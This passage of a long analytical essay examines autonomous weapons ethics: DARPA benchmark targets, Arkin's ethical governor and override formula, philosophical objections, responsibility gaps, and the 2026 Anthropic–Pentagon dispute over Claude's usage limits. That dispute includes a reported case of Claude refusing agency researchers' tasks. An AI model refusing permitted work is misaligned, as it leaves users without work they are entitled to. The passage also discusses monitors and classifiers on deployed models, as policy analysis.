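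DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess, had a first-phase target of 80 per cent. Repeatability, the share of slightly varied trials that get the correct score, had a target of 68 per cent at first and 95 per cent later. Compactness is higher when a benchmark needs fewer inputs. Cutting them from 100 to 40 while keeping most of the coverage gives a score of 2.5.

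None of these targets requires the scores to be ethically sound. A benchmark that gave every weapon the same middling score would always produce a result, always repeat it, and need hardly any inputs. DARPA's definition of repeatability refers to the "correct" score, but DARPA has the contractor propose the ground truth, meaning the right answers. The main safeguard is therefore review by a government evaluation team and an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal questions.

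In the solicitation, DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional. If work began around the time of the announcement, the programme would finish around the end of 2026 even with both phases. The programme's web page, *ASIMOV*, still described the benchmarks as future work in January 2026, and by October DARPA did not appear to have published a finished benchmark or scores for any weapon.

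### Zero for illegal, one for lawful

The most concrete public account of how such scores might work is *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, wrote it with Wagner and other colleagues, including two Lockheed Martin employees. The paper is undated, but the DARPA contract that funded it is numbered as an award from the 2025 fiscal year, which began in October 2024. The paper is therefore later than that, and probably dates from 2025.

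The team starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the team splits it into five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles, and keeps splitting those until it reaches claims that evidence can settle. For example, "the weapon is responsible" might lead to "it takes due care", then to "it checks for protected buildings before firing", and then to a record showing that the software compared the blast area with a hospital's position. The team calls the resulting network an ethics knowledge graph.

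The evidence can prove the lowest-level claims, but not that those claims together establish the higher-level ones. Someone has to judge that these checks amount to due care. Some of the Pentagon's principles also concern how developers worked. DARPA's example for "traceable" is that developers used transparent and auditable methods. This is useful to an investigator, but a weapon developed that way could still kill the wrong people.

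Each principle then gets a number and, optionally, letters. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal. One means minimal compliance with the law, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that baseline. The letters mark ethical merit beyond the law:

- A for double intention, which means actively trying to reduce harm to civilians and accepting some cost to do so
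- B for honour
- C for *jus ad bellum*, the justice of going to war (though the paper's own discussion is about the aftermath of war, so this may be a slip)
- D for reasoning that helps soldiers with hard choices, such as what to do about armed children

The team first assesses the difficulty of the scenario and the capability of the weapon, then combines these with the weapon's behaviour in many simulated variations to produce a score. It has not published the formula or said what quantity a percentage improvement refers to. "25 per cent better" has a clear meaning if one weapon is expected to kill four civilians and another three, but it is hard to see what "25 per cent more traceable" would mean.

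Separating the numbers from the letters is a good idea because it stops a weapon from making up for an illegal attack with honourable behaviour elsewhere, but the line between them can depend on which lawyer sets the legal baseline. Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with the convoy simulation from his earlier work, in which the governor chose a large bomb that endangered a nearby taxi, without checking whether missiles could do the job. One military lawyer might find that lawful and give it a 1, reserving the A for a weapon that tried the missiles first. Another could point out that the duty to take precautions already requires attackers to consider less harmful weapons, and give it a 0.

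### Marking the answer key

However carefully someone builds a test, it can't show that the people who supplied its answers were right. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that every case has a correct answer, attack or hold fire, and that a panel of officers gets 80 per cent of them right. A system that copies the panel perfectly scores 100 per cent on the test and is wrong in one case out of five. A system that is always right scores only 80 per cent, because it disagrees with the panel wherever the panel is mistaken. More generally, if a system agrees with the panel in a fraction $a$ of cases and the panel is right in a fraction $r$, the system's true accuracy can lie anywhere between

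$$|a + r - 1| \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - r|$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, the figure could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. Adding more cases from the same panel would help estimate $a$ more precisely but leave $r$ unknown.

In the Moment's designers can reply that their programme deals with decisions that have no single right answer. They claim only that people may prefer a system that shares their own profile, not that a medic's profile is correct. That is consistent, and for two patients with equal needs it may be all anyone can ask. It is less satisfying when the law forbids a medic to act on the attribute, or when the person who delegates isn't the one who will suffer from a bad choice. DARPA's web page *In the Moment* says that experts in philosophy, law and policy will take part, and they would be well placed to rule out some profiles.

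DARPA has been fairly modest about ASIMOV. Its programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, told The New Republic that the aim was less to capture ethics with a computer than to show more definitively whether anyone can. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales team, told ASU News that international discussion of these weapons had so far been too general, and that his project would look at the readiness of particular systems. This is a fair defence of the research. Even if a benchmark failed, its designers would have had to write down judgements that armies now leave unstated, and critics could then challenge those judgements.

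An early score is weak grounds for approving a weapon. A buyer may take a score of "1" to mean that the weapon is lawful, when it means that one lawyer thought so about a set of simulated cases. Testers can partly fix this. When a judgement is about facts, such as whether a vehicle was carrying soldiers, they can sometimes check the panel's answers against what investigators later found. When it is about how many deaths are too many, there is nothing to check it against, but testers can use a second panel that had no part in the training and publish how the members of both panels voted. A buyer could then see whether a passing mark came from a unanimous panel of five officers or a three-to-two vote.

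## What formal rules preserve and what they lose

Critics of autonomous weapons often object both that machines will decide worse than soldiers and that something would be missing even if they decided equally well. Nobody has built a weapon that attacks and spares exactly the people a good soldier would, but such a weapon would answer only the first objection, so it would not end the argument.

### What a written rule adds

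Written rules have some advantages even when they don't lead to better decisions. A lawyer can read a weapon's constraints before anyone is in danger, but can only guess what a soldier will do from his training and record. After a mission, Arkin's ethical governor can report which constraint stopped it from firing, whereas a soldier who held his fire may not know why. The constraints also don't change late in a long patrol or after a bomb kills half the platoon.

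A rule treats like cases alike, but only if their sensor data are also alike. Suppose a weapon may fire at a man only if its software gives a confidence score of at least 0.95 that he is carrying a rifle. Two farmers cross a field with identical hoes. The software scores one at 0.94 and the other, who is walking in the rain, at 0.96, which permits the weapon to fire only at the second. Soldiers make equally arbitrary distinctions, so this is no reason to prefer them, but it limits the sense in which the rule treats people equally.

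Arkin expects more than consistency. In a collection of papers from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he gives six reasons why robots may come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do:

- a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure
- its sensors may become better suited to the battlefield than human senses
- it has no fear or anger
- designers can keep it from bending new information to fit expectations
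- it can combine information from more sources, and faster
- working beside soldiers, it could report their violations, which might deter some of them

The point about self-protection is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on better engineering. A soldier who gives an approaching man the benefit of the doubt may die, but a robot can wait for the man to shoot. But this advantage shrinks when the robot is guarding people, and an army with a few expensive robots may not want to lose them.

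Arkin offers all six as expectations. He wrote in 2017 that research on ethical software was at a very early stage and that its use in battle was probably a decade or two away. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he relies mostly on the Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, and a robot would only have to do better than the average soldier. That is a fair standard, but the survey covers only soldiers, and nobody knows how a robot would have behaved in the same situations.

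A rough calculation shows how much the missing half matters. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Suppose a robot halved the deaths from misidentification but doubled those from every other cause. For every 100 deaths that soldiers would have caused, the robot would cause slightly fewer if the first figure is right ($35 + 60 = 95$) and many more if the second is ($25 + 100 = 125$).

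The Blog of the APA argues that even if robots merely matched soldiers, a state should use them to spare its soldiers the risk of death, psychological injury and moral harm. The protection from death is clear, but the moral protection is less certain, because the people who launch these weapons may also feel guilty, and Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, notes that there is little research on how using them affects people morally.

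### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that a machine could choose its targets correctly and still be doing something wrong. They ask readers to imagine a sociopathic soldier who isn't cruel but never sees harm to others as a reason against an act. He fights on the just side and kills only lawful targets, but most people would still be uneasy about sending him to war. Purves and colleagues explain the unease by saying that those who kill in war must do it for the right reasons, which neither he nor a machine can do. They accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army, but they see a difference between failing to keep them out and choosing to deploy them in large numbers.

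The source of the unease is unclear. The soldier in the story never breaks the rules, but a real commander couldn't know that, and would worry about what the soldier might do when nobody was watching. Good motives are some of the best evidence that a person will behave well in an untested situation. Readers may still worry about that risk even though the story rules it out. If so, the example supports a worry about unreliable machines but adds little to the case against reliable ones.

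The objection also has an odd consequence, which Purves and colleagues accept. It counts against a mine that could tell a soldier from a child, because that mine would be choosing whom to kill and not for moral reasons, but it doesn't count against an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. They add that sparing the child matters too and could outweigh the objection. That seems right, and it means the objection carries little weight when many lives depend on the choice of weapon.

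### A permission that only people can receive

Two of the three philosophers later tried to strengthen the argument. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that the earlier version "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, replacing them with machines would be an improvement. Their new argument depends on what a soldier is capable of, whatever his actual motives.

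They start from a puzzle. People normally have a right not to be killed, so why does a soldier not wrong the enemy soldier he shoots? Their answer is a sort of contract. Soldiers on each side have a duty to protect their own people, and neither side could do so if the other kept its full rights. Each side's soldiers therefore give up their right not to be targeted by the other's, and gain the same permission in return. Nobody signs this contract, but soldiers take it on when they enlist. (The argument covers volunteers. Skerker and colleagues leave conscripts aside, although conscripts do much of the fighting in many wars.)

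Skerker and colleagues argue that people can give such a permission only to someone who can have duties, which requires understanding what a human life is worth. They think nobody can understand that without having a life to lose and plans that matter to them, and they doubt that a machine could have either. They also argue that an officer can't pass the permission on, just as a client who lets an accountant see her finances hasn't agreed to let him send them to another firm. They conclude that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon wrongs the enemy soldiers it kills, even if he would have shot the same people himself.

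All of this depends on the weapon, not the officer, doing the targeting. Skerker and colleagues agree that a rifle doesn't target anyone and that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is just a means by which a person kills. Their argument therefore applies only to machines advanced enough to take over the targeting but not advanced enough to have duties. Heller denies that a weapon can take over the targeting, because it only carries out rules people gave it. He compares autonomous weapons with the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which goes after any submarine within its range. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to deploying a soldier, since commanders have always relied on deputies they don't directly control. The comparison doesn't answer Skerker and colleagues, because a soldier can have duties.

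A police dog is a better test of the contract argument. It chooses when and where to bite and has no duties, yet most people would say that the officer who released it used force on the suspect. They might hesitate if the officer had let it loose in a city for three days. The argument therefore seems to have some force against weapons that search large areas for long periods. Precise rules weaken it, because the more exactly an officer specifies what a weapon may attack, the more natural it is to say that the officer did the targeting.

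### Mercy towards a lawful target

At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather so much that he hadn't noticed he was exposed. They could lawfully have killed him, but after some discussion they frightened him away instead. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that people should keep this freedom not to pull the trigger. A weapon that fires on everything its rules cover would remove that freedom.

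Heller, who retells the story from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is unimpressed. The soldiers' sergeant complained that the German would tell his friends where the British trenches were, and the German may have gone on to kill people. Heller adds that most modern killing happens at a distance, where soldiers see no face to pity, and that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But in his source, that figure is the share of soldiers in Vietnam who shot at the enemy. It doesn't measure how often a soldier with an unsuspecting man in his sights let him go, which could be much more or much less common than one time in ten.

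A programmer could write a rule for the case, such as "do not attack an unarmed soldier who is unaware of you." It would save some lives, though an enemy could exploit it. Mercy also conflicts with equal treatment. The German at Anzio lived because of who happened to see him, and another man lying in the sun a mile away might have died. Anyone who values written rules partly because they treat people equally has to accept less of this kind of mercy or explain why luck should decide who is spared.

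### Refusing an unlawful order

Purves and colleagues share Matthias's worry that a machine can't resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller replies, as a defender of the governor would, that designers could forbid attacks on anyone the weapon classes as a civilian. He also infers from the number of civilians deliberately killed each year that soldiers carry out illegal orders far more often than they disobey them. That inference is shaky because the death count leaves out orders that soldiers refused.

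Unlawful orders can also take the form of false information. In 1968, officers told the American soldiers going into the Vietnamese village of My Lai that the civilians would have left for market and that anyone still there would be the enemy. The soldiers killed hundreds of villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who could see what was happening, landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors. An autonomous weapon given the officers' briefing as fact would have classed the villagers as combatants and had no grounds to refuse the order. Designers could let the weapon's sensors override what officers tell it, but an army might not want that.

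Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, say a robot must refuse unethical orders, but they also describe an override. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, would each enter a code. The system would list the constraints they were about to break and report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave the override out, so that people can stop the weapon from firing but never force it to fire.

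One detail of the design shows how a formula can lose the meaning of a simple instruction. Let $G$ be true if the governor permits firing and $V$ be true if the operator overrides it. The final permission is

$$F = G \oplus V$$

where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two is true. An override therefore reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator sees a child and hits the override to stop an attack, just as the governor detects the child and withdraws its own permission. Now $G$ is false and $V$ is true, so the weapon may fire. A soldier who hears "stop" from two people doesn't take it to mean "go". The rule that two people must approve any override to fire might catch the error, and elsewhere Arkin and colleagues describe the emergency stop as simply setting the permission to false. A safer formula would give the two commands separate terms, with $A$ for an authorised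 override to fire and $S$ for "stop":

$$F = (G \vee A) \wedge \neg S$$

### Changing a rule that turns out to be wrong

A soldier who realises during a mission that a rule makes no sense can stop following it. Arkin and colleagues would let the governor's constraints change only between missions, and only after telling the operator. This restriction makes the weapon more predictable, but the weapon will keep applying a bad rule until the mission ends. One correction can then fix every weapon that uses the rule, whereas an army cannot correct all its soldiers' habits at once.

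The drawback is that weapons using the same rule also make the same mistakes. Suppose the enemy starts using a new type of ambulance, and each of 1,000 soldiers sees one and has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. Together they will make about 10 mistakes, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 weapons each see one and all use a single rule, which has a 1 per cent chance of getting this type of ambulance wrong. The average is still 10 mistakes, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. If someone can correct the rule after the first few ambulances are wrecked, the worst case will be far fewer than 1,000, so the harm depends heavily on how soon people notice the mistake.

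Arkin's ethical adaptor, which keeps a running total of "guilt", can detect a bad estimate of harm but not a wrong decision to accept that harm. If the bomb in the convoy simulation killed someone in the taxi, as the program had predicted it might, the adaptor would have no discrepancy to add to its total, even if accepting the death was wrong.

People sometimes discover a bad rule by following it correctly and being horrified by the result. Skerker and colleagues mention "agent-regret", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for what people feel after causing harm through no fault of their own. An army could recover some of what it loses here by having people review lawful killings that went as planned, not only those that surprised someone.

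### Who answers for a killing

When a soldier shoots the wrong person, investigators start with the soldier. With an autonomous weapon, nobody decides to fire when it shoots. The decisions came earlier, when someone wrote the rule, someone else translated it and chose its numerical values, and an officer approved the mission.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon does. As Skerker and colleagues set out his argument, an army may wage war only if it can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmer and the commander don't control what such a weapon chooses to do, the machine is not a moral agent, and there is nobody else to hold responsible, so it is wrong to fight with such weapons. This problem is usually called the "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias, later a critic of the governor, introduced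 in 2004. Matthias was writing about machines that learn. He thought that people could always inspect and correct a machine that stored its rules in explicit form, which favours formal rules.

Arkin and colleagues answered Sparrow with software they call a responsibility advisor, which runs before a mission. It checks the operator's identity and date of training, and the operator chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The software then displays each obligation to fire in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator must tick a box for each one. Next, it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues also assign "great responsibility" to those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them for the machine.

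Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. In the cemetery scenario, it displayed the user's obligation to fire on the mission's targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other scenario recreated a video in which a helicopter pilot was ordered to kill a wounded man, and the advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners. These tests show that the program displays the right text, but they left it to later experiments to test whether operators who use it obey the law more often.

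A typed name doesn't fully resolve Sparrow's question of whether blame would be fair. Blaming people for something they don't control may be unjust even if they agreed to take the blame. It becomes fairer if they know what the rule will do, and the advisor helps with that, but an operator could still sign without knowing whether "near" cultural property meant 20 metres or 200. Arkin and colleagues also kept most machine learning out of the ethical components. But if the software that recognises a combatant has learned to do so from examples, the gap that Matthias described reappears there.

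Heller points out that a person who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. Armies already have a gap in criminal responsibility, since a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter usually isn't a criminal, so a gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger. But faults in a rule will more often come from carelessness than from malice, and Heller notes that the International Criminal Court's statute mostly requires intent and knowledge. An engineer who carelessly picks the wrong distance would probably escape prosecution, even if the mistake killed people in many separate attacks. Armies and governments would need other penalties, such as dismissal or compensation.

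Other philosophers doubt that Sparrow identified the main problem. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the crucial question is how fairly the weapons distribute risk, not who is responsible. Schieman worries more that too many people will be to blame than too few, because many of us could come to share the blame for wrongful killings by machines acting on our behalf. Formal rules make shared blame more likely, since they leave a record of everyone who approved them.

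### Whether critics idealise the soldier

Most of these losses matter only if soldiers have the qualities that machines lack. Heller, a professor of international law, argued in 2023 that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. He cites decades of psychological research on how bias, exhaustion and fear distort decisions, and predicts that machines will eventually obey IHL better than soldiers do. In 2024 the legal scholar Marta Bo replied, as did Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who write about the ethics of war. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller's 2025 response, quotes their main objections.

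Schwarz and Renic accused him of treating soldiers as irredeemably flawed while trusting technology that companies oversell. He agreed that companies oversell the technology, but pointed out that neither reply denied the research on soldiers. He also restated his standard that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it proves that the weapon obeys the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city.

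Bo's best objection is that there are no clear benchmarks for human decisions and few statistics on human targeting errors. This is a problem for Heller's standard, because a state can't prove that a weapon matches its soldiers if it doesn't know how often they are wrong. Heller replies with psychological experiments and figures on how accurately soldiers shoot, but these measure only parts of the task, and shooting accuracy doesn't show whether a soldier chose the right target.

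The critics also argued that test data won't represent a real battlefield. Heller answered that the same is true of soldiers' training, and that machines can practise in many more situations. He added that exercises can't give recruits a realistic fear of death, which a machine doesn't need. His point about fear is good, but his answer helps less with surprises, because a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include, and they might not have thought of children playing in an abandoned tank.

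Heller goes too far when he says that IHL mostly follows a "machine logic" of simple categories that depend on visible behaviour. That description fits uniforms and many tanks, but it doesn't fit white flags, which countries interpret differently, or a civilian who steals weapons from a base, because his status depends on his motive. Heller does accept that some cases need human judgement, such as that of two boys playing with toy guns.

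He claims that his position, unlike his critics', could be proved false. His standard can be tested for a given weapon in a given situation. But his prediction that machines will "eventually" do better has no date, so a bad result in any one year wouldn't refute it. His critics' view is no easier to test if they would reject a weapon even after it had saved civilian lives, and he is right to press them on whether they would.

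Bo also objected that comparing people with machines is unrealistic, because armies mostly combine the two. Heller granted that this matters. People may trust a machine's recommendations too much, but they may also reject good ones. He wants humans in the loop only where the weapon can't be trusted. That advice is hard to follow, because an operator often has to decide whether to trust a recommendation before anyone can check it.

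In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Schwarz writes that years of scholarship have not closed the responsibility gap because so much of the effort has gone into making systems comply with the law, and what is lawful isn't always ethical. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, which means answering to those an act affects and treating them as human beings rather than data points.

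This is a fair criticism of the responsibility advisor. The operator who types a name accepts responsibility within the army, and the advisor's reports go to commanders, lawyers and officials. Nothing in the design provides for telling the family of a passenger in the taxi why he died. But written rules could make that easier, because an army that kept proper records could tell the family which rule allowed the strike, who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since, which is more than many families learn after a soldier fires.

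## Company, armed forces or government: who sets the limits

An army can tell a family who approved a rule, but that person may not have been entitled to approve it. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, fell out with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, over who was entitled to set limits on Claude's use. Anthropic wanted its terms to forbid two uses, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for anything lawful. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose but objected to letting a supplier decide.

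### Two exceptions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

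For a while nobody at the Pentagon treated these two restrictions as a danger. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the Pentagon and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

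Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's proposals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He wrote that the proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. On surveillance, Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

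The company that trained a model is a credible source on how reliable the model is, but it has no special knowledge of whether surveillance law is out of date. A member of Congress or an ordinary citizen may judge that just as well.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since together they treated the company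 as both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes. The Pentagon then told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

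A company that refuses to sell its product for some purpose has little power to prevent that use if the customer can buy from another supplier. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

Michael had a better argument. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it could have left an executive deciding by phone whether an operation went ahead. A flat ban would have given the company less influence over particular operations, because officers could have planned without Claude from the start. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions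 beyond the usage policy.

The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality or morality, or about Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

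### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its red lines included "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which sounded much like Anthropic's position. But Transformer pointed out that OpenAI promised human control only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

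The difference is easy to see in logic. If $u$ is a proposed use of the model, Anthropic's restriction has the form

$$\text{AutonomousWeapon}(u) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not use the model for } u$$

and OpenAI's adds a condition:

$$\text{AutonomousWeapon}(u) \wedge \text{HumanControlRequired}(u) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not use the model for } u$$

The Pentagon largely decides when the added condition is met, because it writes the policy. Nuclear weapons would meet it, since American policy has been to keep a human in the loop for any decision to use them. But the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so OpenAI's term may forbid very little that the Pentagon would otherwise do. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen it, but the protection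 is only as strong as the policy in force at that time.

OpenAI also said that, as technical safeguards, it would supply its models only through the cloud and keep them off "edge devices" such as drones, on the theory that a weapon can't rely on a link that an enemy could cut. The Atlantic, as cited by Transformer, reported that Anthropic rejected this reasoning because battlefield networks now connect drones to data centres. A model in a data centre could pick the targets and leave only the final approach to a small program on the drone.

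OpenAI would also run and update classifiers, programs that screen how people use a model. A source told The Verge that such programs could not confirm whether a person had reviewed an attack, and that OpenAI's would not be allowed to block anything the government judged legal. If OpenAI can update them while the Pentagon is using the model, it has a technical means of interfering that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement and excluded Anthropic, citing Anthropic's supposed ability to interfere as one reason. The deciding factor seems to have been which company would let the government make the final decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

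### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the one before them while they heard the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran, and its forces were still using Claude.

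The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users type. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, telling him "we are very close here" on the contract they were still negotiating. She concluded that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

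On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product in a way that affects how the product works. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought this statute also required a malicious motive, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

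The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order describes a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and records that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. That is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in combat. The majority's more general concern is reasonable, because Anthropic trains each new model and a new one may refuse tasks the old one performed. The Pentagon tests every new model before approving it, which should catch common refusals but might miss rare ones.

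At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

The ruling could make other companies reluctant to train refusals into their models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes 17 former officials who told the court that no company could keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

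On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

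As of 20 November, Michael still considered Anthropic a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC this was because the company would not let customers use Claude for weapons development or battlefield management. RedState's account, however, is that Anthropic had permitted weapons development.

### Contract, training and law

People on both sides spoke of "limits" or "restrictions" without always distinguishing between a promise in a contract, behaviour trained into a model and a legal rule. The table also includes department policy, which people easily mistake for law.

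| Where the limit is | Example | Who can change it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | The company and the Pentagon, by agreement | Mainly the Pentagon, since Anthropic cannot see how it uses Claude |
| Training | A model's refusal to do certain tasks | The company, in its next model | Anyone who can test the model |
| Department policy | Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Pentagon officials, and Congress if they keep it informed |
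| Law | The duty of distinction | Legislatures, or states by treaty | Military lawyers, and courts in the few cases that reach them |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the Pentagon, a leak or the press.

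A trained refusal works without the customer's cooperation, but it suits some limits much better than others. Suppose someone asks a model to rank the vehicles in a photograph by how likely each is to be a missile launcher. The model can't detect whether an officer will study the ranking or a drone will act on it at once. A company can write "no weapons that choose targets without a person" into a contract, but it can't reliably train a model to follow that rule, because a forbidden request may look exactly like a permitted one.

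Law has the advantage of applying to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself. But no American statute or treaty obligation bans autonomous weapons as such. Under "any lawful use", the remaining constraints are therefore IHL's general duties, which are hard to interpret, and whatever limits the Pentagon sets for itself.

### Directive 3000.09 and the January memo

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has long treated "appropriate" as flexible, so the amount of judgement required depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer might exercise enough judgement by choosing an area and a class of target before launch. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

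Much of it concerns procedure. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it should stop or request instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if the military need is urgent.

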